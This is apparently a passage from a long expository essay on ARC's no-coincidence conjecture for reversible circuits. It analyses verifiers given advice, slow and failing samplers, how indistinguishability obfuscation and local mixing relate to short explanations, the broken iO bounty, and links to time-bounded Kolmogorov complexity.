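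Neyman suspects the conjecture would survive if "99%" became "all but an exponentially small fraction". The short-description verifier can meet that standard too. A margin of t + 1 bits keeps the share of random circuits it accepts below 2^(−t), so at n = 100 a margin of only 101 bits out of 27.9 million brings that share below one in 10^30.

Most planted structure saves far more than that. Before the disguise, each gate on the example sampler's last wire must either preserve that wire's value or always flip it. Of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits, 4! × 4! = 576 preserve the value of a given wire, and another 576 always flip it. Either restriction leaves one gate in 70, which saves log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits per gate. The last wire passes through 10,000 gates, so the total saving is about 61,000 bits.

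Purely statistical oddities can also shorten the description. If a circuit uses some kinds of gate much more often than others, a decoder can give the common gates shorter codes.

The generator circuit from the previous section has only about 450 gates. A designer can pad it with gates that do nothing until it matches the size of a random circuit, and some tens of thousands of bits are still enough to describe it. The verifier accepts the padded circuit even if no one points out the bottleneck.

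For circuits of other sizes, the natural comparison is with random circuits of the same size. (Read literally, the 99% clause concerns only circuits with exactly n² layers, so a verifier could accept all others without looking at them. ARC is not wedded to its exact formulation and would want to revise it if some verifier made it trivial.)

### Samplers that outrun the verifier

Both verifiers are limited because they must run the sampler or decoder in polynomial time. Any one polynomial-time sampler fits, because the verifier's designer can choose a large enough polynomial. Blank padding in the advice can give the verifier more time, since the conjecture measures running time against everything the verifier reads. But the same polynomial must then work for every circuit.

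A critic could use a sequence of samplers D₁, D₂, D₃, …, where Dₖ takes about |C|^k steps to produce a circuit of size |C|. Whatever polynomial limit the designer sets on the verifier's running time, the critic could choose a sampler that takes longer. So no verifier that reruns the sampler could handle the whole sequence.

These samplers soon become too slow to use in practice. For a circuit with a million gates, at a billion steps per second, D₂ takes 17 minutes, D₃ takes 32 years and D₄ takes 32 million years. But the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including those that would take too long to build.

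Tzameret and Zhang draw the corresponding distinction for pseudorandom generators. In cryptography, the adversary can run the generator, so an adversary who can guess hints can always guess the seed and check it. Complexity theorists also study generators that the adversary doesn't have time to run. The usual definition of security still makes sense for these generators even if the adversary can guess hints, because the adversary can't check a guessed seed.

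A slow sampler, however, isn't automatically a counterexample. It might spend 32 million years choosing a circuit with an idle wire, and a fast verifier could accept that circuit for its idle wire alone. The critic would have to show that no fast verifier can accept Dₖ's circuits while accepting few random ones. The nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, doesn't show this. It guarantees that verifiers with more time can recognise some sets exactly that faster ones cannot, even with hints. The verifier here doesn't have to be exact, because it may also accept many circuits that Dₖ never produces.

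ARC believes the conjecture probably holds even if the advice must be quasi-linear, meaning its length is at most |C| times some power of log |C|. A record of the sampler's coins can be too long to meet this limit. For example, a sampler might use |C|² coins, which V_D could still read in polynomial time. Defending this stronger version of the conjecture would therefore require a more compact kind of advice.

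### Samplers that sometimes fail

Suppose a sampler is fast, but its outputs have P only with high probability. If its program and coins are together at least 8 bits shorter than a random circuit's description, the short-description verifier accepts every output. But a sampler can easily use too many coins for this. If the example sampler makes ten million replacements and uses 30 coins for each, the disguise alone takes 300 million coins, over ten times the number of bits needed to write down the circuit. V_D still handles that sampler because its outputs always have P. Neither verifier handles a sampler that uses as many coins and whose outputs occasionally lack P.

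Even very rare sampler failures can make the test "some coins lead to C" accept every circuit. Suppose a sampler uses 200 more coins than the log₂ N bits needed to describe a random circuit, and fails with probability 2^(−100). Of its 2^200 × N possible coin strings, 2^100 × N lead to failures, which is enough for every one of the N circuits to appear 2^100 times by mistake.

A natural repair is to require that *many* coin strings lead to C. A circuit's weight is the probability that the sampler outputs it. Under ARC's recipe, each of the N circuits has weight 1/N. The weights under any sampler add up to 1, so at most N/128 circuits can have weight 128/N or more. A verifier that accepts only those circuits accepts fewer than 1% of the N circuits, however often the sampler fails.

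This repair also covers nearly everything that the sampler plants. Only about N × 2^(−n) circuits have P, so the ones with weight below 10^6/N have a total weight of at most about 10^6 × 2^(−n). At n = 100, that is less than one in 10^23. So when the sampler outputs a circuit with P, that circuit almost certainly has a weight of at least 10^6/N.

The verifier still has to check that a weight is large, and it cannot count the coin strings one by one. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser found a method that uses a random hash function, which scatters all the coin strings over a large number of bins:

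1. Set the number of bins between the number of coin strings that would give C a weight of 128/N and the number that would give it a million times 1/N.
2. Pick one bin at random.
3. Ask for a coin string that falls in that bin and leads to C.

Almost every bin contains such a string if C has a large weight, but almost none does if C has a small weight. A hint can't help find a string in a bin that has none.

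The conjecture doesn't allow its verifier to make random choices, so the verifier needs a fixed, short list of hash functions and bins that works as well as random ones. Generators secure against adversaries with hints can supply this list. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek, whom Tzameret and Zhang cite, helped develop such generators from unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. The advice then contains an answer for each entry on the list, and the verifier accepts if most answers are correct.

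Under those assumptions, a single fast sampler that usually succeeds leaves very little room for counterexamples. The only outputs with P that might still be counterexamples are circuits that the sampler produces not much more often than ARC's recipe does. The conjecture covers these circuits too, but the sampler hardly planted them.

### A sampler that sometimes outputs a random circuit

The clearest case is a sampler D′ that mixes planted circuits with plain random ones. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs D, which always produces a circuit with P. On tails, it outputs a circuit built by ARC's recipe.

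When the coin lands tails, D′ can output any circuit of the relevant size. A verifier that accepts C whenever some coins make D′ output C would therefore accept every circuit of that size, so the coins of D′ are useless as advice. At first, this seems an easy way to defeat the coins argument.

The outputs of D′ that have P fall into two groups. Some are circuits that D can produce. The old verifier V_D accepts all of these, with D's coins as advice, whether D′ produced them on heads or tails. The rest are circuits that D cannot produce, and they can appear only on tails, when ARC's recipe happens to produce one.

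A verifier that also handled the second group would accept every circuit of that size with P, which is what the conjecture requires. D′ is therefore as hard to handle as the conjecture itself. None of that difficulty comes from the planting, because the second group would contain exactly the same circuits if D′ skipped the heads branch and always output a random circuit.

Circuits that have P without anyone planting it are also extremely rare. At n = 100, the chance that D′ tosses tails and then draws a circuit with P is about one in 10^30. Someone who ran D′ for a lifetime and kept those with P would almost certainly have only circuits made by D, and V_D would accept them all. To use D′ against the conjecture, a critic needs an argument about the unplanted circuits with P.

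## Can obfuscation hide the structure from a verifier that is given advice?

Obfuscation cannot hide a circuit's structure from a verifier with the right advice, though it may hide the structure from everyone who sees only the finished circuit. The advice can include the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits, so the verifier can repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. This works even with perfectly secure obfuscation, because the obfuscator's security covers only tests that work without such advice.

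### The definition of iO

Let O be the obfuscator, and let λ, the security parameter, be a number that sets how hard its output should be to attack. The standard definition of iO, which appears for example in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), has two conditions:

- Correctness: O(C) computes the same function as C, whatever coins O uses.
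- Indistinguishability: if C₀ and C₁ have equal size and compute the same function, then every efficient test accepts O(C₀) and O(C₁) with almost the same probability. The difference must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every fixed c.

Cryptographers once hoped for the stronger guarantee in ARC's description, under which the code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recounts in his survey *Obfuscation* (2026) that a 2001 result ruled this out. Someone who has a program's code can always do things that someone who can only query it cannot, such as running the program on its own code.

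The weaker definition, iO, hides very little by itself. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, note that iO would exist even if P equalled NP, in which case there would be no cryptography. An obfuscator could then efficiently find the first circuit, in some fixed ordering, that computes the same function as C. Equivalent circuits would have identical obfuscations, which satisfies the definition. To hide something useful, a designer has to combine iO with a one-way function or a pseudorandom generator.

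### What iO rests on in 2026

In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave the first construction of iO from well-studied assumptions. There were four of them, each of which must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time:

- Learning with errors (LWE): it is hard to solve linear equations when a small error disturbs each one.
- Learning parity with noise, modulo a large prime: it is hard to solve linear equations when most are exact but a few are badly wrong.
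- There are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, as in Goldreich's generator.
- A certain problem about hidden exponents is hard in groups that have a special multiplication-like operation called a bilinear map.

A later version of the construction does without LWE.

A large quantum computer could break these schemes by solving the problem about hidden exponents. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, propose a replacement based on lattices, the regular grids of points behind LWE and most quantum-resistant cryptography. But according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, every current lattice-based iO candidate needs new, non-standard assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of these. Agrawal, Modi and colleagues,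 in *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, broke an assumption that cryptographers had widely considered safe. Some recent iO proposals use assumptions from the same family.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about highly structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which include those behind plain LWE. The attack is also far from practical. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would need far more than 2^1,000 operations against current encryption standards.

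A draft from August could matter more for plain LWE. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Daniel Simon claims in the draft to have a fast quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier work links to LWE. The draft only sketches several of the proofs it depends on, and the claim is contested.

Neither result affects the version of the Jain–Lin–Sahai construction that avoids LWE, though a quantum computer would break that version. The security of iO against ordinary computers therefore depends on much the same assumptions as it did in 2021. These schemes are also far too slow to be practical. Buterin puts their running time above λ^10, which at λ = 100 is 10^20 steps, or more than 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. This doesn't matter for the no-coincidence conjecture, because λ^10 is a polynomial.

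### An obvious fact that nobody can prove

Christiano and colleagues use iO to argue that a trivial fact about a circuit can become infeasible to prove. They start with a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs 1, pad it with useless gates, and obfuscate it. Someone who receives only the obfuscated circuit has no efficient way to prove that it always outputs 1.

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to 2k. For any 2k-bit string y, let C_y be the circuit that reads a k-bit input z and outputs 0 if G(z) = y and 1 otherwise. The argument compares the obfuscations of three circuits:

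- the constant circuit, padded to the same size as C_y;
- the random-target circuit, which is C_y for a random string y;
- the seeded circuit, which is C_y for y = G(r), where r is a random seed.

A random y lies outside G's image with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k), by the same counting argument as for the generator circuit. If y is outside the image, C_y never outputs 0, so it computes the same function as the constant circuit. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can then tell the obfuscations of the two circuits apart.

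Because G is secure, no efficient test can tell the obfuscated random-target circuit from the obfuscated seeded one. An attacker with such a test could take a string y that is either random or an output of G, build C_y, obfuscate it and run the test to learn which kind of string y is. So no efficient test can tell the obfuscated constant circuit from the obfuscated seeded circuit either.

But the seeded circuit outputs 0 on input r. Consider any efficient prover that reads a finished circuit and tries to write down a valid proof that it always outputs 1. On the seeded circuit it must fail, since the statement is false. If it often succeeded on the constant circuit, then running it and checking its proof would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the greatest advantages that tests of this kind can achieve against the obfuscator and the generator, the prover's chance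 of success on the constant circuit is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2^(−k).

At k = 128 the last term is about 3 × 10^(−39), and the other two are negligible by assumption.

The conclusion also holds for property P. Negating the obfuscated circuit's output and then applying ARC's reduction from the second section gives a reversible circuit that has P exactly when the obfuscated circuit always outputs 1. So no efficient prover can establish P from the finished circuit.

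The argument also covers heuristic methods. An efficient estimator given only the finished circuit must produce nearly the same distribution of estimates for the constant and seeded circuits, so it cannot assign high confidence to one and low confidence to the other.

### The proof that exists anyway

The obfuscated constant circuit does have a short proof, which consists of the original circuit, the random bits the obfuscator used, and a proof that the obfuscator never changes what a circuit computes. The prover in the argument above fails because it has to find those random bits.

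This argument requires the obfuscator to preserve the function for every choice of coins. If unlucky coins could occasionally change the function, the coins would only make it likely that the finished circuit always outputs 1. Since none can, no coins turn the constant circuit into one that outputs 0 on r, so the test "some coins turn the constant circuit into this one" separates obfuscations of the constant circuit from those of the seeded circuit without error. This doesn't break iO, because iO protects only against efficient tests, and this one needs somebody to supply the coins.

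If G is a demi-bits generator, no obfuscator can erase even this difference by turning the constant circuit and the random-target circuit C_y into the same finished circuits. Their obfuscations must almost always differ, even though no efficient test can distinguish them. To see why, suppose that one set of coins for C_y and another for the constant circuit gave identical results. Together, the two sets of coins would be a short proof that C_y always outputs 1, and hence that y is outside G's image. Because G is a demi-bits generator, most strings y have no such proof.

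A seed can prove that a string came from a generator, but there is usually no comparable proof that a random string did not. Demi-bits security relies on this asymmetry, and it limits a verifier's ability to recognise random strings. ARC's verifier only has to recognise planted circuits, so demi-bits security doesn't rule it out.

Demi-bits do imply that, for most strings y, no choice of the obfuscator's coins turns C_y into a circuit with a short proof that it always outputs 1. If many y had such a proof for some choice of coins, a checker could take y, guess the coins and the proof, and certify that y is outside G's image, which would break the demi-bits generator. The obfuscation isn't needed for this, because C_y itself already has no short proof.

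| Circuit before obfuscation | Always outputs 1? | Short proof of this | What the construction record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant circuit | Yes | Exists, but is infeasible to find | It started as a circuit that always outputs 1 |
| C_y with random y | Almost certainly | None for most y, if G is a demi-bits generator | It outputs 0 only if y happens to be one of at most 2^k outputs of G |
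| C_y with y = G(r) | No | None, because the statement is false | It outputs 0 on r |

No efficient test can distinguish these three circuits after obfuscation, but a verifier given the right advice can tell the constant circuit from the other two. For C_y with random y, the construction record shows the generator's bottleneck, which explains why the output is constant, just as it explained P for the generator circuit.

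### A better-disguised candidate

The reversible circuits built so far return the first 2n bits unchanged, so a few test runs are enough to tell them from random circuits. A careful designer would also hide this pattern.

M, the generator circuit from the second section, XORs a generator's output and a fixed random string s into z. The new circuit applies a secret scrambling permutation A, then M, then another secret scrambling permutation, B. Both A and B send strings that end in n zeros to strings that end in n zeros, and all other strings to strings that don't. The scrambling neither creates nor removes hits, so the new circuit has P exactly when M does.

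If A and B were uniformly random permutations of this kind, and M had P, the result would be a uniformly random choice from all the permutations with P. This is because A and B relabel the inputs and outputs at random without mixing the two kinds of string, and such relabellings can turn any permutation with P into any other. No feasible number of tests could distinguish the result from an ordinary random permutation, since the only difference is that it has no hits, and hits are so rare in an ordinary one that the tests would almost certainly find none there either.

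In practice the designer would use ciphers with short secret keys for A and B. One kind of step scrambles the first 2n bits in a way that depends on the last n. Another treats the last n bits as an element of a finite field and multiplies it by a nonzero element that depends on the first 2n bits. This multiplication maps zero to zero and nonzero values to nonzero values, as the design requires. Several rounds alternating these two steps would plausibly look random, though this would need a proof.

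The designer then obfuscates the whole circuit. The obfuscated circuit has no visible bottleneck or idle wire and shows no unusual behaviour in tests. If the generator is a demi-bits generator, then for most s the circuit also has no short proof of P.

The obfuscated circuit still has an explanation. The advice contains the two keys, the string s, the random bits the obfuscator used, and a note about the bottleneck inside M. The verifier uses this advice to rebuild the circuit and accepts.

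This sampler can fail, because s may fall in the generator's image, and its obfuscator may use far more coins than it takes to write down a random circuit. In the previous section, that combination could make a verifier accept every circuit. Here it is harmless, because the obfuscator's coins never change the function. For example, if n = 512 and the keys for A and B are 128 bits each, the keys and s total 768 bits, so every circuit the verifier accepts computes one of at most 2^768 functions.

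A random circuit from ARC's recipe sends the all-zeros input to a uniformly random string of 1,536 bits, because each group of three wires in the last layer goes through a uniformly random gate. The circuit therefore agrees with any given function on that input with probability 2^(−1,536). The chance that it computes one of the 2^768 functions is at most 2^(−768), far below the 1% allowance.

### Obfuscating reversible circuits by local mixing

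This candidate needs an obfuscator that outputs reversible circuits, but standard iO outputs ordinary ones. Canetti and colleagues describe how to embed an ordinary circuit in a reversible one by adding workspace wires. To keep the workspace from leaking information, their circuit leaves its input unchanged unless the workspace starts at zero. Testing random inputs would immediately reveal this, because nearly all of them would come back unchanged.

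Their main proposal, local mixing, obfuscates reversible circuits directly. It repeatedly picks a few neighbouring gates and replaces them with other gates that compute the same function. A circuit with n wires and m gates becomes one with n wires and a number of gates proportional to λm. Each replacement is easy to undo, but they hope that many of them together erase the original structure. The idea comes from statistical physics, in which many small collisions bring a gas to equilibrium.

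The first of the construction's two stages obfuscates only random circuits of limited length. Two obfuscations of the same random circuit must look no more alike than obfuscations of two unrelated circuits that compute the same function. The obfuscated circuit must also hide the original from someone who knows what each half of it computes. Canetti and colleagues give informal arguments, not a proof, that their method for this stage is secure.

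Stage two extends this to all circuits. *Program obfuscation via local mixing*, a set of notes by developers who implemented the scheme, lays out the steps:

1. Choose a random circuit and obfuscate it twice. Follow one result by the other in reverse. The combination does nothing, because the second half undoes the first, but it should look like a random do-nothing circuit.
2. To obfuscate a single gate g, find a gate of the same type in the do-nothing circuit. Rotate the circuit so that it starts with that gate, moving whatever came before to the end, and relabel the wires to match g.
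3. Delete that gate. The remaining gates must undo g, and each gate in this scheme is its own inverse, so they compute g itself.
4. Do this for every gate of the original circuit, join the pieces in order, and obfuscate each join again to hide the seam.

The proof that stage two is secure needs a new assumption about random reversible circuits with a known function. Take any circuit C, however structured, and cut it into a first part C₁ and a second part C₂. Draw a random circuit R. Then compare two ways to produce a long circuit equivalent to C:

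- draw one at random from all circuits of a certain length that compute the same function as C;
- draw a random long circuit equivalent to C₁ followed by R, and join it to a random long circuit equivalent to R in reverse followed by C₂.

The assumption, called split-circuit pseudorandomness, is that no efficient test can tell the results apart. It extends the conjecture that random reversible circuits of polynomial length behave like random permutations. That conjecture is implicit in a 1996 paper by Timothy Gowers, the mathematician whose proposal about coincidences inspired ARC. The new assumption is stronger because the test can examine the gates as well as the outputs.

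Canetti and colleagues warn that even if the assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it. Cryptographers usually gain confidence in an assumption by generating challenges and failing to solve them, but nobody knows how to sample these circuits efficiently, and there is no feasible way to confirm that a given circuit does nothing.

### Attacks and later versions

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo an implementation of local mixing. They generated a random circuit of 1,024 gates on 64 wires and obfuscated it into more than 200,000 gates. To win, an entrant had to find an equivalent circuit with at most 1,024 gates.

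*Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (Killari, 2025) describes how a programmer with no previous knowledge of iO did it. Killari built a table of every circuit with up to three gates on up to four wires, which took over a gigabyte. A program then searched the obfuscated circuit for short runs of gates that had a simpler equivalent in the table, and replaced them. This alone more than halved the circuit, to under 100,000 gates. Killari then added random swaps of neighbouring gates that don't affect each other, which brought new combinations together. Killari also added a method for finding wires that a group of gates didn't need. The circuit shrank to 1,023 gates, and eventually to fewer than 800.

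The organisers checked the entry by running both circuits on random inputs. The attack provides stronger evidence that the circuits are equivalent, since each replacement preserved the function exactly. A log of the replacements would be a short proof of equivalence, so in this case someone found such a proof without seeing the obfuscator's coins.

The organisers later acknowledged that a bug in their obfuscator had made the challenge easier. Canetti and colleagues maintain that a correct implementation would resist this type of attack. The attack therefore shows that one implementation was weak, but not whether the design is secure.

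Newer versions rely less on mixing alone. In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes steps that prepare the circuit before mixing, because mixing by itself has trouble removing some kinds of leak. He calls the approach a "wild and risky bet" that follows many failed attempts to hide secrets in programs. The argument for its security resembles the one for hash functions, which people came to trust through decades of attack and repair rather than a reduction to a clean mathematical problem. Supporters hope that AI can shorten that process to a few years.

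Other cryptographers have started to build on the idea despite the risk. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) extends it to quantum circuits, but assumes that the local mixing can be done securely and does not show how.

### The list of replacements as advice

Whether local mixing is secure makes little difference to the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a designer starts with a circuit that has P for an obvious reason and mixes it. The advice is the starting circuit and the list of replacements. The verifier checks each replacement by trying every setting of the few wires involved, and confirms that the last replacement produces the finished circuit. This works even if nobody can work out the list from the finished circuit.

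This advice is simpler than a general record of coins. The verifier doesn't need the obfuscator's program or a proof that it works, because each replacement can be checked separately. The list can be any sequence of valid replacements between the two circuits, including one much shorter than the sequence the obfuscator used. Reversing the list gives complete instructions for removing the obfuscation.

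Stage two of the construction follows the same pattern. The advice contains the random circuit used to build each do-nothing circuit and the replacements that produced its two halves. Undoing those replacements leaves the random circuit followed by its reverse, and the two cancel gate by gate.

The list of replacements can be long, but its length is polynomial. The developers estimate in their notes that one stage-one obfuscation on 128 wires takes about 460,000 replacements. Suppose each replacement swaps up to four gates for four others in a circuit of about a million gates. Identifying the gates to remove takes about 80 bits and describing the new ones takes about 100, so the list comes to about 83 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The developers also describe a more cautious version with n⁵ replacements, or about 34 billion on 128 wires. At the same number of bits per replacement, that list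 would take up several hundred gigabytes.

If replacements of this kind could connect *every* pair of equivalent circuits in a polynomial number of steps, they would provide advice for far more than planted circuits, but this would also imply NP = coNP. ARC's reduction turns any unsatisfiable circuit D into a reversible circuit that flips every bit of z on all inputs, which is equivalent to a row of NOT gates. A short list of replacements between the two would be a short proof that D is unsatisfiable, so every unsatisfiable circuit would have such a proof. This answers the question in the notes about why NP = coNP would follow.

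*Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023) reaches a related conclusion from physics. It argues that the space of circuits with a given size and function generally splits into disconnected regions, so no sequence of permitted replacements, however long, leads from one region to another.

So some circuits with P may be impossible to reach by a short list of replacements from a circuit with an obvious reason for P. A designer cannot use local mixing to produce them from such a starting point, because every run of the obfuscator creates a short list of replacements.

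## What about circuits with the property that nobody planted?

The construction record works as advice when somebody built the circuit to have property P. A commenter on LessWrong raised a harder case with ARC, in which the circuit is drawn uniformly at random from all reversible circuits of depth n that have P, and asked why we should expect that particular circuit to have a short explanation.

Nobody knows an efficient way to make this draw. An efficient sampler that could output every circuit with P and no others probably doesn't exist, because its coins would be a short proof of P for every circuit that has it, and NP would then equal coNP. A slow method is to generate random circuits, test each one, and keep the first that has P. The coins from this method don't help a verifier, who would still have to test P, because once we drop the coins for the discarded circuits, the rest only spell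 out the circuit that passed.

Replying for ARC, Neyman estimated that a circuit without special structure is extremely unlikely to have P, so a circuit that has P probably has it because of some structure. Neyman added that ARC had sampled small circuits in the way the commenter described, and the reason they had P was obvious on inspection.

### Accident against structure

Another commenter doubted the whole approach. They cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility and argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true".

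Hilton replied that this depends on how many chances a coincidence had to happen. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten of them will, and those need no explanation. ARC's principle covers only coincidences that are much too rare to expect from the number of chances. An accidental P is that rare once n reaches 16, according to the count in the first section.

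That deals with flukes at large n. To complete the comparison, we need to know how often a random circuit has P because of its structure. One simple way this can happen involves only a single bit. Take one of the last n input wires, which carries a 0 on every relevant input. Suppose each gate the bit meets passes it to one of the gate's three output wires, either always unchanged or always flipped. If the bit ends up on one of the last n output wires after an odd number of flips, that wire always carries a 1, so P holds.

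The chance of this is easy to work out. Four of a gate's eight possible inputs have the bit equal to 0, and a random gate sends them to a random four of the eight outputs. There are 70 ways to choose those four outputs. In six of them, a single output wire carries the bit (three wires, flipped or not), so the bit survives each layer with probability 6/70 = 3/35. After L layers, a surviving bit has about one chance in three of being on one of the last n wires, and one in two of having flipped an odd number of times. Since there are n wires to start from, the chance of P by this route is about

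(n/6) × (3/35)^L.

For one gate on three wires, this gives 1/70, the same figure as in the first section. At that size, every circuit with P has it because of a surviving bit.

The table compares this route with pure accident. Each entry is k in a probability of e^(−k), so smaller entries mean more common circuits.

| n | Accident | Surviving bit, n² layers | Surviving bit, n layers |
|---|---|---|---|
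| 3 | 8 | 22.8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 39.7 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 88.4 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 120.2 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 245.2 | 24.1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 551.8 | 35.9 |

In ARC's circuits, which have n² layers, flukes are more common than circuits with a surviving bit up to n = 6, and less common from n = 7 on. At n = 10, circuits with a surviving bit outnumber flukes by about e^779 to one. Flukes still exist at that size, as the count in the first section showed, but drawing circuits uniformly at random would practically never produce one.

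A verifier can handle circuits with a surviving bit without any advice, by following each of the last n wires from gate to gate and checking whether the bit survives.

Neyman guessed, without working through the mathematics, that P holds for an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. The Chebyshev argument in the first section supports his guess by giving an upper bound of about 2^(−n) on that fraction, and the surviving bit gives a lower bound of about e^(−2.46n²).

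### What the small experiments can tell us

Neyman reports the experiments very briefly, without giving the number of layers, the values of n, the number of circuits ARC looked at, or a description of the obvious structure.

Going by the table, if their circuits had n² layers and n was below 7, most of those with P should have had it by accident, and obvious structure would be a surprise. But the commenter had asked about depth n, where they may have seen surviving bits. At that depth, surviving bits are about as common as accidents when n = 3 and some 300 times as common when n = 4. (The accident column is only rough for such shallow circuits, because a few layers don't mix their inputs well.) At n = 5, about one circuit in 260,000 has a surviving bit that gives it P, so a laptop could find plenty of examples.

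If ARC used shallow circuits, its observation is what one would expect, and it is weak evidence about deep circuits, which have far more room for a hidden reason. Trial and error can't supply better evidence. With n² layers, random sampling finds enough circuits with P only for n up to about 4, where nearly all of them should be flukes. At n = 7, where structure should become the main explanation, finding one would take around 10^52 attempts. A cleverer search might find examples, but whoever ran it would have to show that it didn't favour circuits with simple structure.

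### Structure that nobody has described

By Neyman's estimate, flukes are negligible at large n, but a verifier may still be unable to check the circuits that remain. In the estimate, a circuit with P counts as structured if it doesn't have P by chance. This doesn't guarantee that the structure has a short description or that there is a fast test for it.

Unknown kinds of structure could also give P to many more circuits. At n = 100, about one random circuit in 10^10,668 has P because of surviving bits, while the proved upper bound on the fraction of random circuits with P is about one in 10^30. If the true fraction is anywhere near that bound, almost every circuit with P has it for a reason that nobody has described.

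Even if the typical circuit with P has a surviving bit, the conjecture also covers all the untypical ones. For example, some circuits flip every bit of their input using a million tangled gates. There may be no short list of replacements that turns such a circuit into a plain row of NOT gates, as the previous section explained. A uniform draw would almost never produce such a circuit, but the verifier still has to accept it.

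ARC does have a proof that covers every case in a simpler setting. An Alignment Research Center researcher described it in a comment on the conjecture. Take three groups of n vertices, and join each pair of vertices from different groups with probability about 1/√n. The number of triangles is then around n^1.5, give or take n^0.75. A graph with n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, is more than n standard deviations above the mean. That is too far for any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to get there by luck. ARC proved that every such graph has advice that a linear-time verifier can check, and that random graphs almost never do. (With polynomial time, the verifier could simply count the triangles.)

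The researcher's hint for a more general version, to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices, suggests how a proof can work. Each matrix records the edges between two of the groups. Subtract the average density from one of them. The surplus of triangles is then at most the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, times the square roots of the numbers of edges in the other two. Those square roots multiply to about n^1.5, so a surplus of n^(1.75+ε) requires a stretch of at least n^(0.25+ε), and random matrices of this kind only reach about n^0.25. The advice is a vector that the matrix stretches too much. (If a graph simply has too many edges, the verifier can see that directly.)

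So in this setting, every outrageous coincidence must involve the same kind of structure, whether or not anyone planted it. ARC found the reason relatively uninteresting, and moved on to circuits because these graphs were not rich enough. Nobody has a comparable inequality for circuits.

### A short description that takes too long to read

Every circuit with P can be described more briefly by its position in a fixed-order list of all the circuits with P. Of the N circuits that ARC's recipe can produce, at most about 2N × 2^(−n) have P, so the position takes at least about n − 1 fewer bits than log₂ N. At n = 100, that saves 99 bits out of 27.9 million. The saving could be larger, but it can't exceed about 35,400 bits, because the list has to include all the surviving-bit circuits.

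A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The list shows that circuits with P have a lower K than typical random circuits. More generally, any strange property of a model lowers its K, and ARC describes showing this as a simple exercise.

But K doesn't limit running time. The obvious program for turning a position back into a circuit has to test up to 2^(27.9 million) circuits for P. The short-description verifier from the third section needs a decoder that runs in polynomial time. The description only has to save 8 bits, so the conjecture would follow if 8 of the 99 bits of every circuit with P could be saved using a fast decoder.

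The version of K with a time limit t is K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints the string within t steps. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) discusses how the two measures can differ enormously. For any fixed time limit, there is an m-bit string that no program shorter than m bits can print within it, because there are fewer such programs than m-bit strings. A program of only about log m bits can find the first such string by searching, but it is very slow. There is no reason to think that this string has P when read as a circuit, so it isn't a counterexample, but it does rule out any general theorem that a low K implies a low K^t.

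Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, warn that central properties of Kolmogorov complexity don't automatically hold when decoding must be efficient. ARC expects limits on time or other resources to matter when its estimates fail, but says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

### Compression with hints

The fast decoder can use a hint, because the verifier already receives advice, which can include the hint as well as the description. The count of short descriptions still works if each description leads to at most one circuit and a wrong hint produces no output.

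Language compression is the general problem of describing any member of a set A in about log₂|A| bits, so that a fast decoder can recover it. *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2025) solves it almost perfectly for every set, using a decoder that gets hints, a shared random string, and answers to questions about whether a string belongs to A. For strings of m bits, the excess over log₂|A| is only of order log m. In the earlier *Language Compression and Pseudorandom Generators*, the excess was of order log³ m. For circuits at n = 100, log³ m is about 15,000, far more than the guaranteed saving of 99 bits.

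A hash function shows how this can work for circuits with P:

1. Use the shared random string to pick a hash function whose values are slightly longer than a position in the list.
2. Describe the circuit C by its hash value. With high probability, no other circuit with P has the same value.
3. Give the decoder C itself as the hint. It checks that C has the right hash value and that C has P, and then outputs C.

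The last step is the difficult one, because checking that C has P is what the verifier was supposed to do. If hints always made this check possible, NP would equal coNP.

The decoder could make do with a looser test, which accepts every circuit with P but very few others. With hints, that test would be exactly the verifier that ARC conjectures to exist. So fast compression and the conjecture are almost the same claim. If some verifier accepted every circuit with P and only an exponentially small fraction of random ones, as Neyman suspects is possible, this method would compress every circuit with P by a number of bits that grows with n. In the other direction, a saving of slightly more than 8 bits would give the conjecture, once a fixed list replaces the random string under the assumptions described in the third section. (The 99% version alone is too weak for the first direction, since a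 test that accepts 1% of circuits saves fewer than 7 bits, and the overhead uses those up.)

### Does cryptography rule out fast compression?

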